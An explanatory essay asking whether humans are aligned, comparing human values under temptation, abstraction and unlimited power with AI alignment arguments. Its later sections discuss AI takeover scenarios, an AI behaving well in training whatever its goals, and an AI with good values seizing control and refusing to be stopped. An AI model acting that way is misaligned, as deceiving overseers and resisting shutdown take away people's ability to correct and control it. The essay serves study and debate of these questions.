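# Are humans aligned? Human values and judgement under pressure and in abstract environments

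## What it means to call a human aligned

AI researchers call a system aligned when it reliably tries to do what it should. Most writing on alignment is about machines, but we can also ask whether a person reliably tries to do what they should, and in which situations. The question is of interest partly because AI research often uses people as the benchmark. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) argues that nobody should expect more alignment from an artificial agent than from "well-behaved humans and trained animals". This comparison is reassuring only if well-behaved humans still behave well when the stakes rise.

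A short argument on this point took place in 2023 on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper had announced a new blog there, Planned Obsolescence, and readers fell to discussing how much an AI system must understand about goodness before anyone could safely let it automate science. One commenter thought the bar was fairly low. An average human, this person wrote, understands goodness well enough to do science without catastrophe, while falling far short of a benevolent ruler. The commenter's explanation was that ordinary people are unsure what is good, and so avoid breaking common-sense morality: the everyday rules most people share, such as not killing, stealing or lying, and helping those in need. (Whether those rules would be enough for someone with unlimited power is a further argument.)

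Another commenter replied that it depends what "science" includes. If it includes building and testing nuclear weapons or artificial general intelligence, then the average human doing science is unaligned. The commenter also objected to treating alignment as a yes-or-no property, because people understand some environments well and others badly. Leading an army to victory can bring intense status and money, as can leading a company to build superintelligent AI. Modern economies and science require so much abstract knowledge that a decent person can fail to grasp what is happening and make terrible choices. The commenter thought this applied even to people with strong common-sense morality, and to many hypothetical cases in which people could modify their own minds. The commenter also doubted that ordinary people are morally unsure, because those who feel most righteous seldom act with much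 humility.

Neither commenter offered evidence beyond examples, but the reply is testable. If it is right, the same people should choose well in familiar settings and noticeably worse under strong temptation or when they cannot follow the consequences of their actions.

AI safety has a history of treating alignment as a yes-or-no property. *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’* describes, and questions, a view that divides advanced AIs into those with a human "utility function" (roughly, human goals) and those motivated to take over or eliminate humanity. Under this view, humans count as aligned automatically because they supply the standard, so asking whether they are aligned is pointless unless somebody names a standard that a human could fail.

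### Aligned with what?

People use at least four standards to judge whether a human is aligned: an employer's intent, the interests of other people, evolution's "goal" of reproduction, and what is morally right. A person can do well on one standard and badly on another.

The narrowest sense of alignment is alignment with an employer. In Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, like a human assistant doing their best for a boss. The assistant may misunderstand the boss, or try and fail, and still count as aligned. Cotra's *“Aligned” shouldn't be a synonym for “good”* (2023) argues that even perfect alignment is not enough to make AI good for the world, because it means only that AI systems won't want to deliberately disregard their designers' intent. In Cotra's example, if Google asked a perfectly aligned system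 to sell its customers' private information, the system would help as willingly as it would with harmless engineering work. Human employees pose the same problem, since a bookkeeper who keeps false accounts for a fraudulent firm is aligned with the employer but is doing wrong.

A commenter in the 2023 thread thought the line between aligned and good was blurrier than this. The commenter argued that nobody who asks for more advertising revenue means "at any cost", so a powerful servant has to understand a good deal of what the employer considers good to follow the instruction. That is surely true, and human staff infer unstated limits all day. But those limits are the employer's, and an employer with few scruples has few of them. *“AI Alignment” is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* recommends separating the choice of goals from the skill of achieving them, because people tend to take "aligned"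 to mean "good". Motive is a further complication with people, since some employees share the employer's aims while others work for the wage, and it is hard to tell which is which until someone offers them a better wage.

*AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), an essay by a researcher in evolutionary psychology, starts from the claim that humans are not aligned with each other at any level of organisation above the individual. For example, a servant cannot please everyone in a household with two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. In a platoon, the lieutenant, sergeants and soldiers all want to win and to live, but they differ over careers, families and risk, and the interests of nearby civilians may not count at all. Readers objected that some improvements would please almost everyone, such as saving a person who is dying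 of cancer. The researcher accepted this in principle but doubted it in practice, because so many values become partisan, and also conceded that people in most cultures agree that murder is worse than assault, and assault worse than theft.

So there is plenty of conflict over what to do but much less over which acts are worst, and Minai's proposal makes use of this difference. An agent has "bounded alignment" if its behaviour is almost always acceptable, though not necessarily optimal, to almost everyone it deals with or affects. Minai considers a universally aligned human unrealistic and bounded alignment the most that anyone can ask. A considerate neighbour easily meets this standard, but a considerate general may not if the people on the other side are among those who must find the behaviour acceptable.

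Evolution has no intentions, so its "goal" is shorthand for the tendency of genes that lead to more copies of themselves to become common. One participant in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* notes that most people today are far from single-mindedly promoting their own genes, and counts this as misalignment. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* concludes the opposite from the success of the species: if a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. Both observations can be true, and the disagreement is largely over whether to judge individuals or humanity as a whole. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that selection gave people a set of wants that includes more than children, and that people mostly still pursue that set. On this view, people who choose not to have children are following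 other wants that are just as old.

This last account is the most useful for judging people because it focuses on what they want and on what happens when their surroundings change. None of the three accounts has much to do with ethics. For example, a man who fathers fifty children by deceit does very well if judged by reproduction.

The remaining standard is what is morally right, which is closest to what the LessWrong commenters had in mind. People disagree about what that is. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) divides the difficulty into deciding what the target should be, finding out what people want and what actions will lead to, and coping with a target that changes with social norms. All of this applies to judging humans. But much human conduct can be judged without a finished moral theory, since common-sense morality already condemns killing bystanders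 and faking results. It gives much less guidance on how much a person owes to distant strangers, and anyone making a judgement about that has to say which moral view they are relying on.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different standards. If a volunteer obeys an experimenter's order to hurt a stranger, the volunteer is aligned with the experimenter's instructions, and the experiment tests whether people do right under authority. Experiments on haste and large rewards also test whether people do right, and competitive games, where one player's gain is another's loss, measure alignment with other people as well. Surveys about large numbers and distant victims can show whether people's judgements match the values they already profess. Evidence from war needs particular care because loyalty to commanders and restraint towards enemy civilians are measured separately, and one can rise while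 the other falls. Records from companies and laboratories can show employees serving an employer in ways that harm the public. The histories of the atomic bomb, recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists combine from different sources) and advanced AI bear mainly on moral rightness and on how much good intentions achieve. Evolution's standard matters mostly for self-modification, where a person might trigger an evolved reward without doing what the reward once encouraged.

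### Three ways to choose badly

Even with the standard settled, a bad outcome does not show that anyone was misaligned. Großmann makes this point about AI by imagining that a system in the year 2000 invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that Transformers later did severe harm to society. Judged only by results, the system was misaligned all along, although its action fitted everyone's intentions and knowledge at the time. Großmann prefers to judge an action by what was knowable in advance, as negligence law does. People should be judged the same way, even when this counts against them, since someone who drives home drunk and hits nobody has still chosen badly.

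When a choice does turn out badly, there are three explanations to consider.

A value failure is a bad choice that a person makes because they want the wrong thing or care too little about others. For example, a landlord knows that a tenant's boiler leaks dangerous fumes but doesn't fix it because repairs cost money.

In a judgement failure, the person means well but misunderstands the situation or its consequences. For example, a father might misread the label on a bottle of medicine and give his sick child twice the proper dose.

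A coordination failure occurs when people each make a choice that makes sense for them, but the choices together produce a bad result. For example, parents drive their children to school because traffic makes walking dangerous, when most of that traffic comes from parents doing the same.

It matters whether a disaster comes from bad character, a misunderstanding or the situation people are in, because the remedies barely overlap. A warning about fumes won't change the behaviour of a landlord who already knows about them, but a fine might. A fine would do little for the father, who needs a clearer label. The parents may be kind and well informed, but each would still be taking a risk by letting a child walk while everyone else drives. They need a change that applies to all of them at once, such as closing the street to cars at half past eight.

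A rough test is to ask what would have changed the choice. If knowing the true facts would have changed it, judgement failed. If the person would have chosen differently had everyone else been bound to do the same, coordination failed. If neither would have made a difference, the problem is probably the person's values.

The test is harder to apply when what people want affects what they believe. An executive who stands to make a fortune from a product has a reason not to look closely at evidence that it is dangerous. The executive may sincerely believe the product is safe, which looks like a judgement failure, but more information won't help much if the executive avoids reading it. Sincere moral conviction causes a different problem. The LessWrong reply mentioned fathers who beat their children for minor sins because they think it is their duty. Such a father may fully understand what he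 is doing to the child. He is aligned by his own standard, but by the standard of common-sense morality this is a value failure, since he wants something he should not want, so "aligned" needs a named standard each time it appears.

Institutions can also go wrong when nobody means harm. Großmann describes a study of predictive policing, in which police use a computer model to decide where to patrol. More police in a district observe more crime there, and their observations go into the model, which then directs even more police to the district. This loop can keep escalating even when officers accurately record the crime they see. The error is treating the figures as if patrols had no effect on them, so officers of better character would not fix it. Großmann concludes more broadly that alignment "does not compose", meaning that well-aligned individuals can still form a badly behaved group.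 The school run illustrates this well enough for people, but the experiments behind the conclusion mostly involve AI agents, and Großmann admits that none of them established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

### Rare conditions and reassuring averages

The LessWrong reply rests on two ideas about environments. One is distributional shift, which happens when a mind faces situations different from those in which it was formed or trained. The term comes from machine learning, where a system that behaves well on its training examples may behave badly on unfamiliar ones. Similarly, somebody may learn fairness among family, friends and colleagues and then have to set policy for millions of strangers, though it is unclear how far the analogy holds for people.

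The other is the superstimulus, a reward far stronger than those a motive evolved to respond to. Candy is a mild example, since it is usually sweeter than ripe fruit. The commenter gave the stronger examples of the status and money that go to a victorious commander or to the head of a company that builds superintelligence. A superstimulus mostly threatens values, because it gives people a powerful reason to want the wrong thing, while an environment too abstract to follow mostly threatens judgement. The two can easily occur together, as they would for the head of the superintelligence company.

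Both conditions are rare in most lives, and this makes them easy to miss. Suppose a person errs once in 10,000 ordinary choices, but once in 3 under rare conditions that make up 0.1% of all choices. Over a million choices, the count comes out like this:

| Conditions | Choices | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 100 |
| Rare | 1,000 | 1 in 3 | about 333 |
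| All | 1,000,000 | about 1 in 2,300 | about 433 |

About 77% of this person's errors come from a thousandth of their choices, made under rare conditions in which they are over 3,000 times as likely to go wrong as usual. Their average still looks excellent, at one error in 2,300 choices. An employer would get little warning from references or past conduct. Even an employer who reviewed 1,000 of the person's choices at random would have about a 72% chance of finding no error made under the rare conditions.

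The numbers are invented, and real people may be nothing like this. Still, someone with a good overall record can behave very badly in particular conditions, and only evidence from those conditions can settle whether they do. Scale makes the problem worse. Großmann observes that even a tiny failure rate in an AI system produces many failures over millions of uses, and that copying can spread a single failure widely. People cannot copy themselves, but one mistake by a head of government can affect a whole country.

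The average error rate also depends on the job. Suppose the same person is promoted, and the share of their choices made under the rare conditions rises from 0.1% to 10%. Their overall error rate goes from 1 in 2,300 to about 1 in 30, even though their character and ability haven't changed. Minai's "almost always acceptable" plausibly describes this person before the promotion, but would be an exaggeration afterwards.

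## Theory: would a human be safe with unlimited power?

The most extreme promotion would be to unlimited power, with nobody able to overrule or remove the person who held it. No human has ever had such power, so the arguments about it are theoretical. Most come from writing on AI risk, where the fear is that a superintelligent machine will take control of the world and rearrange it to suit its goals. Several writers have noticed that their reasons for distrusting such a machine seem to apply to people too.

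### The argument from fragile value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supplied the main premise in *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it inherits human morals reliably and in detail, because human values have many parts and losing just one can ruin the result. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted pleasant feelings, but didn't care whether they were about anything real, might feel that it had found the perfect lover without ever meeting anyone. A mind that didn't value conscious experience might make genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

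Yudkowsky claims that more than one possible omission is fatal, not that every omission is. But readers often conclude more broadly that if a powerful agent's values are even slightly wrong, and it pursues them as hard as possible, the result will be worthless or horrible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this idea in the essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024).

The nearest thing to a formal argument for this is extremal Goodhart, in which two measures that agree in ordinary cases stop agreeing under extreme optimisation. (It is named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) Suppose two friends often eat out together, and one mainly wants quiet while the other mainly wants good food. If the quiet restaurants in their town happen to be the good ones, they will seldom argue. But the quietest possible restaurant has no customers and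 no cook, so it serves no food. When someone can search every possible option, the best one by their measure may be, on average, only about as good by yours as one picked at random. If the options are all the ways of arranging matter, a random one would contain no people.

Carlsmith then asks why this worry should apply only to machines, since nothing in the argument is specific to them. Some of Carlsmith's friends endorse what Yudkowsky considers ruinous, such as endless repetition of the best experience, or bliss with no connection to reality. Suppose they would still endorse it after reflection, that is, after thinking their values through with more information, time and consistency. Then a world optimised for their values would be nearly worthless to Yudkowsky. They would be "paperclippers" relative to Yudkowsky, a term that comes from the stock example of an AI that turns the universe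 into paperclips.

Less exotic differences might have the same effect. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observes that moral systems agree about everyday cases because people designed them to fit those cases. Nearly all of them approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. Alexander compares them to train lines that share the same stations through the middle of a city and then end up on opposite sides of the map. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want to eliminate suffering. They think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Classical utilitarians could also split among themselves over slightly different definitions of happiness. Selfishness makes agreement harder still, because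 each person wants good things for themselves.

People share bodies, genes and much of their upbringing with each other, and no AI shares these with them. Carlsmith grants this, but notes that nobody has shown people are similar enough for the argument to fail.

The last step applies the same reasoning to your future self. Your values may shift slightly when you read a book, watch a documentary or fall in love. If any small difference in values is fatal, the only safe ruler is you as you are now, not the person you will be next year. This lack of faith in every mind except one's own at this moment is the "deeper atheism" of Carlsmith's title.

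Carlsmith doesn't believe this conclusion, and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. The essay describes where certain premises lead, and Carlsmith thinks they are questionable in many ways. The extremal Goodhart argument isn't conclusive, since it doesn't settle when and why two sets of values stop matching. Carlsmith also expects that very many people would do far better things with the universe than fill it with paperclips. The step about your future self is a good reason to doubt the premises. Most people would happily leave a decision to themselves a year from now, and if they are right to, small differences in values are not always disastrous.

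### Would people agree in the end?

One reply is that people differ now but would converge on reflection. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". It is also in tension with Yudkowsky's argument about AI that failed predictions correct a mind's false beliefs, but nothing comparable corrects its goals. A mind that resolves its inconsistencies could therefore settle on any of a huge number of goals. The same could be true of people, since their motives are also inconsistent and differ slightly from person to person. Even if people would converge on reflection, a dictator might never reflect.

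But people may not need to converge. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that human values are a region, not a point. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on chance events during reflection. If so, a stranger whose values fall within that range is, by your standard, no worse a ruler than one of the people you might have become.

Grace also doubts that value is fragile in the sense that matters. Faces are fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks human. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but AI systems that learn from large numbers of photographs almost never do, and their errors are mostly too small to notice. Grace is arguing against the fear of slightly misaligned AI, but people also learn many of their values from examples, so we should expect most differences between people's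 values to be differences of emphasis.

This seems right about most people, but not all. Carlsmith's friends give no weight to contact with reality, and some people have almost no concern for strangers. These people lack a whole part of human values, so safety depends a good deal on which human gets the power.

A ruler's other values might matter less if one of them were a sincere wish for everybody else to get what they want. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that value is fragile, but makes an exception for agents who put real weight on the right thing. An egoist who kept 99% of the galaxies and gave away the rest could still leave everyone on Earth extremely rich. Some people hope that once a person's selfish desires are satisfied, generous ones will guide what they do. But the evidence from rich countries isn't very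 encouraging, since people there who have plenty keep working for more and give little to strangers.

### When a rival's best world is good for you

A simple model shows what the fragility argument depends on. Let V be how good an outcome is for you, and U how good it is for a rival who is about to take power. Suppose U = V + X, where X is an error independent of V. X is an error by your standard, and the rival would say the error is yours. Let V and X both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

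Now the rival finds an outcome that scores 10. The average value to you of such an outcome is

E[V | U = 10] = 10 × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = 10 × 1/2 = 5.

Since V and X vary equally, each supplies half of a high score on average. Fewer than one outcome in a trillion scores that high for the rival. If you had searched equally hard for yourself, you would have found an outcome worth about 7.1 to you, so the rival's rule gets you about 71% of what your own would. That percentage stays the same however hard the rival searches, so under these assumptions value isn't fragile.

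The results are very different if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. The last column below uses an error with the same average and standard deviation as before, but a heavier tail (a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom).

| Outcome's score for the rival | Average value to you, normal error | Average value to you, heavy-tailed error |
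|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, you would be slightly better off than with the bell curve at a score of 2, but you would get almost nothing at 100. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain why. When the error follows a bell curve, extreme errors are so improbable that a very high score most likely comes from a large V and a large X together. With a heavy-tailed error, it most likely comes from a huge X and an ordinary V.

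Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of both results for independent V and X in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error X is light-tailed enough and V has no upper limit, your expected value grows without limit as the rival's score rises. It falls back to its starting average if V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X and X is "subexponential", which roughly means that when the sum of two draws is huge, one of them was huge by itself. If V has the heavier tail instead, nearly all of the rival's effort benefits you.

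A rival with a heavy-tailed error might disagree with you only mildly about nearly everything, but care enormously about a few strange possibilities, such as the eternal glory of a dynasty. You could know this person for years without learning how much they cared about those possibilities.

How bad it is to fall back to the average depends on what the ruler is choosing among. The average outcome is life as usual if the options are policies that governments might plausibly adopt, but death if they are all arrangements of matter. One reader of Thomas and Kwa's post objected to the word "catastrophic" because the average is where we started. The reply was that for a very powerful agent, the average might be better understood as putting the world into a random state.

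The model has a serious weakness, which Thomas and Kwa admit. It covers regressional Goodhart, where selecting on a noisy measure also selects for noise, but they consider extremal Goodhart more important overall. Because V and X are independent in the model, the rival can never do worse for you than average, but a real ruler can, since rulers' gains often come at other people's expense.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that V and X are independent. If they are normal with covariance C, the fraction in the equation above becomes (Var(V) + C) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2C). You still gain without limit as long as your value varies more than the error does. But suppose the error varies more and tends to run against you, as it might with a spiteful rival. If Var(V) = 1, Var(X) = 4 and C = −1.5, an outcome that scores 10 for the rival is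 worth −2.5 to you, even without heavy tails. When Majka and El-Mhamdi add a heavy-tailed error that is largest where true value is low, optimisation drives the true value to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a case in which the harm is infinite, although the error averages zero at every level of true value.

Agreement about the most important outcomes doesn't guarantee safety either. A comment on Thomas and Kwa's post gives an example where the error is zero whenever V is above 1 or below −1, and normal with a standard deviation of 2 in between. This rival judges every very good or very bad outcome perfectly and makes errors only about mediocre ones. But wildly overrated mediocre outcomes are much more common than superb ones, so the search keeps finding mediocre outcomes. The comment gives the limit of your expected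 value as 0. It is actually 1, the top of the mediocre range, which is still a poor result for unlimited power.

"Slightly different values" is too vague to settle whether a person would be a safe ruler. The answer depends on how extreme their rare disagreements with you are, and whether what they want comes at your expense. Nobody has measured the tails of human moral disagreement. Kwa and colleagues tried a similar measurement on two AI reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, and found the scores broadly consistent with light tails.

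### Would common-sense morality be enough?

A ruler might not need perfect values to be safe. In the 2023 LessWrong discussion, one person replied that if a superintelligent AI cared about common-sense morality for its own sake, we could let it act more or less freely. On this view, nearly all the complexity of human values is in the everyday moral rules, and an agent that reliably kept all of them would probably want to find out what humanity would choose on reflection, and then do that. If this is right about a machine, it should also be right about a person with the same powers and morals.

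The objection is that people who are sure of their morals are often cruel. Examples from the discussion include the fathers who beat their children and a father who murders his daughter because somebody raped her. An AI trained to "act morally" might become cruel in the same way, and might see any attempt to correct it as a trick to make it do wrong. The objector was willing to trust a highly reflective person, with an IQ of at least 130, who habitually considers consequences, duties and virtues, but few people fit that description, and even fewer rulers do.

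The two sides are partly talking about different things. The optimistic claim is about someone who reliably keeps *all* of common-sense morality, which includes listening to others and admitting mistakes. The murderous father doesn't refute that claim, because he enforces one rule and breaks a far more important one. But his case does show that moral conviction is poor evidence that someone keeps all of common-sense morality, and conviction is most of what outsiders can see.

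Even a ruler who passes faces another difficulty. Common-sense morality is mostly about what one person may do to another, but somebody who controls everything must also decide how many people should exist, whether anyone may live forever, and what to do about the suffering of wild animals. Moral theories that agree on ordinary cases disagree on these questions, as in Alexander's analogy of train lines that separate. A ruler could leave the questions to everybody else, but only by giving up much of their power.

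### Who would seize power?

The discussion so far has not specified who the ruler is, but unlimited power is unlikely to go to a person chosen at random. Tom Davidson considers this in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note that compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over for itself.

Davidson first compares typical cases, and expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average human. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still does. Training rewarded the chatbots of early 2025 for seeming kind and honest. Developers can also watch a model much more closely than a society can watch its members.

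But an average human wouldn't seize the world, and an average AI might not either. If an AI did, its developers must have failed to make it obedient, though they may have partly succeeded in giving it good values. Davidson would expect a person who did so to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). People can also be sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson considers less likely in an AI. They are also more likely to blunder in dangerous situations, at least if they ignore good advice. However, Davidson notes that people often behave badly to get ahead, and a secure ruler amid great abundance would have less need to.

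The effect of selection is easy to underestimate. Suppose 5% of people would rule cruelly, and that they are ten times as likely as others to seize power. Among those who do seize it, the share who are cruel is

(0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.5 / 1.45 ≈ 34%.

If 5% of people are cruel, and cruel people are ten times as likely as others to seize power, then about 34% of those who seize it will be cruel. If they were only twice as likely, their share would be about 10%, and if they were a hundred times as likely, it would be 84%. These numbers are invented, but small biases could add up to a factor of ten. In an organisation with four levels of promotion, each favouring cruel candidates by 1.8 to 1, cruel people would be slightly more than ten times as likely to reach the top. The other 66% aren't a random sample of decent people either, since they also seized power that nobody gave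 them.

Davidson posted the note on LessWrong as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, and readers disputed it at length. Several thought the comparison was right only if alignment turns out to be easy. They argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, so good behaviour there proves little about what it would do if it controlled the world.

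In the replies, one reader argued that hardly any competent person wants humanity to go extinct, while an AI with unpredictable goals might well cause extinction. A second reader answered that we don't know this, because no human has ever had that much power. Past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, and this reader thought Hitler might plausibly have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth at will. The first reader replied that most human desires beyond physical needs are about other people, so even someone who wants everyone to cower in fear needs other people to exist. The second reader wasn't reassured, and suggested that AI companions might be more entertaining than human ones and just as good at cowering.

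Other readers thought that a human takeover would at least be easier to recover from, because a dictator sleeps, ages, can change their mind and has heirs who may turn out better. But a dictator with superintelligent advisers could ask them for immortality and protection from assassins, and might alter their own brain, which would remove most of these safeguards. One participant hoped that a dictator would ruin only the nearest places and leave distant galaxies alone, since few power-hungry people have strong opinions about them. Another replied that many people have ugly views about how everyone everywhere should live.

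Davidson leaned towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, while one reader got the opposite impression from the same arguments, but both were comparing two disasters. Even the readers who preferred a human dictator mostly hoped that the dictator would die, lose interest or change their mind, and hardly any argued that the dictator would rule well.

### Neither corrigible nor sovereign

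Most people, then, would fail as absolute rulers by somebody's standard, and a fair number would fail by almost everyone's. Yet most people are safe enough as neighbours. Carlsmith, writing in late 2025, tries to explain this using two terms from Yudkowsky. A sovereign is an agent you could trust with unlimited power and no oversight. A corrigible agent may have imperfect values but is willing to let those in charge correct it or shut it down.

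Carlsmith notes that humans aren't trying to kill everyone, even though they are neither fit to be sovereigns nor corrigible. They aren't fit to be sovereigns because they don't share one another's values exactly, and they aren't corrigible because they resist being killed or brainwashed, which are the human versions of shutdown and correction.

If nearly everybody fails both tests and society still functions, the tests may be wrong. There is a good case against the sovereign standard in particular. Because almost everyone fails it, it can't be used to tell a kind neighbour from a dangerous one. It also tests how far a person would go in pursuit of their long-term goals, but people are safe mostly because they refuse to do certain things at all. You can trust an honest accountant with your savings without knowing what future they want for the universe. Carlsmith similarly wants AI developers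 to aim for systems that refuse to seize power, whether or not their ultimate goals are perfect.

A reader of Carlsmith's earlier essay offered a different argument for the same conclusion. You are probably no worse off among 8 billion people than you would be among 800 million, even though each new person reduces your relative power and doesn't share your exact values. This suggests that adding powerful agents with different values to the world isn't always bad for you. The reader allowed that the newcomers could make you worse off if they were warlike or formed a coalition against you.

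This argument doesn't explain why the other 8 billion people are safe. In Grace's account, particularly evil people mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable because it isn't in their interests, and this kind of restraint probably weakens as an agent becomes more capable. Carlsmith likewise attributes much of our peaceful coexistence to checks and balances, and observes that it involves "a heavy dose of not having to find out" what others would do as dictators. So the fact that people live together safely under the constraints of police, rivals and elections is little evidence of how they would behave without them. A balance of power isn't enough by itself either, because having several powerful agents won't help you much if none of them care about you.

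The sovereign standard is therefore wrong for judging people in ordinary life, but it becomes more relevant as a person faces fewer checks. It would be the right test for someone about to gain permanent control of a superintelligent AI. Hardly anyone could pass it, so the sensible response is to stop anyone from gaining such control rather than look for a better candidate.

For people with great but limited power, partial corrigibility is a more useful standard. We ask officials to accept an audit, a court ruling or dismissal, but not death or brainwashing. A true sovereign would fail this test. As Carlsmith points out, even an AI with perfect values would take over the world and refuse to be stopped, though it would do good things afterwards. Other people couldn't check in advance that it would. A president who would fight off an assassin but leaves peacefully after losing an election is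 corrigible in the way that matters to everyone else, while one who cancels the election is not, even if the planned reforms are good.

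## Theory: does human judgement hold up in unfamiliar conditions?

A president who obeys every court ruling can still make a terrible decision before any court hears about it, and if the decision is unprecedented, the judges may be no wiser than the president. In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who designed a forerunner of Bitcoin, argued in two LessWrong posts that people probably handle novelty about as badly as machine-learning systems do.

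Those systems have trouble with distributional shift and with adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit a system's weaknesses. An image classifier may correctly label a photograph of a panda, then call it a gibbon after someone changes the pixels too slightly for a person to see. Dai saw no reason to think human values would be free of similar problems. People learn their values in a limited range of situations, much as the classifier learns from a limited set of photographs.

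Before drawing this comparison, Dai had thought of human errors as something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases in a program that otherwise works. Afterwards Dai suspected that people behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, with "a lot of bad behavior all around that region". This view is much more pessimistic, because a society can fix bugs as it finds them, whereas almost any large change in how people live could take them out of a small region of sensible behavior.

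Dai worried even about AI systems that sincerely try to help. Such a system might give people power faster than they develop morally, so that their values no longer apply or give essentially random answers. It might offer things that some part of human motivation can't resist, such as far stronger versions of today's addictive video games and social media. Or a user might ask for help thinking about ethics and get an extremely persuasive but wrong argument. A search for whatever the user likes best may unintentionally turn up an option that exploits a flaw in the user's judgement, much as in extremal Goodhart. Dai noted that new technology would cause some of these problems without AI, but expected AI to speed up invention more than it speeds up our understanding of how to handle inventions.

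Other people might also use AI to manipulate us on purpose, and Dai thought the attackers would have the advantage. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the new belief or done what the attacker profits from. A defender has the much harder task of telling manipulation apart from useful information, and anyone who avoids this task by refusing to listen to other people will stop learning from them. People with simple, fixed convictions are in a stronger position because they don't think they have anything to learn, so they can block every message that might change their minds.

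### Can someone's values be wrong?

One reader asked how anybody's values could fail in this way. The classifier is wrong because the photograph shows a panda, but a person's values are the standard for what that person values. The reader expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations, not to rank them at random.

Dai had no formal answer, but pointed out that we already treat some values as more arbitrary than others. A value that you learned as a child in familiar circumstances, or that you can defend with deep reasons, is more your own than one you hold because a cosmic ray hit your brain. Values that people get by extrapolating at random to unfamiliar situations seem more like the one caused by the cosmic ray. Dai also accepted part of the objection. Values apply to our mental models of the world, so when a situation is too alien to model, we may have no judgement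 about it.

People can recognise afterwards that their values misfired in a situation, yet misfire again the next time they are in it. A gambler may understand on Sunday morning what went wrong on Saturday night and be no less likely to repeat it the following Saturday. Another reader overlooked this delay in arguing that either we can never identify the situations in which our values misfire, and the problem is hopeless, or we can identify them, and then our complete values never really misfire.

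The most hopeful reply in the threads was that people can reason explicitly and notice when they don't understand a situation well enough to judge it. The reader who gave it fully expected quick, intuitive value judgements to be "horribly wrong" outside current environments, but wasn't convinced that careful ones would be. Explicit reasoning has already worked in environments very unlike those humans evolved in. The adversarial examples that fool a machine, by contrast, are often nearly identical to the examples it learned from, which shows that its judgement is much more fragile than ours.

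Most of reasoning's great successes are in subjects that provide feedback. If an engineer's sums are wrong, the bridge falls down, but a wrong moral argument may have no visible consequences for decades, and the people who accepted it may approve of the consequences when they come. Dai granted that reasoning might reach correct moral judgements, given enough time and discussion with friendly people. But Dai thought this might be true only of the few people who are especially good at reasoning, and that even they could go badly wrong in the meantime.

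Dai himself proposed consulting people who never have to leave the conditions in which their judgement is sensible. Each would be a whole-brain computer simulation of a person, living among others in a familiar, supportive virtual setting where nobody could manipulate them. A powerful AI could take its ultimate goals from whatever a group of these idealised people would conclude. Running the simulation would need far too much computing power, so the AI would instead learn from real people, treating what they said only as evidence of what the simulated group would conclude. If the real people later became corrupt, the AI could stop relying on them.

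Sheltered people may not understand what they are judging. One reader gave the example of the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who, by the reader's account, thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners until he voluntarily underwent it. The reader accepted the reply that the idealised people could choose any experience they thought they needed, once they were ready for it. Another objection was that these people would still have ordinary human weaknesses, and that an inaccurate simulation might judge worse than the original person.

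The proposal's idea that good judgement depends partly on a person's surroundings seems right, even if nobody ever builds such a simulation. Societies already act on this idea in small ways. Courts sometimes isolate juries from the news, and many countries give people a few days to cancel a contract they signed with a door-to-door salesman.

### Gut feeling or reflection

Dai counted moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. The commenter cousin_it disagreed, and thought that reflection leads people in all directions while low-level instincts keep them safe. In cousin_it's example, a person's grand theory of society implies that they must kill a class of people to bring about a golden age. The person also has a gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong, and cousin_it thought they should trust that feeling.

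Dai replied that gut feelings also come from a narrow range of experience. Suppose you are playing a game on a very powerful computer and discover that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Is it all right to shut it down? Does it matter whether you save it first, or whether you plan to resume it? What if you can't save it, but could recreate the same creatures from a random seed, the number that determines all the program's chance events? What if identical creatures are living on other computers, or in a second copy of the game on yours? Do you have to give them happier lives than they would naturally have had? Dai added that leaving the game on forever isn't a safe choice either, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

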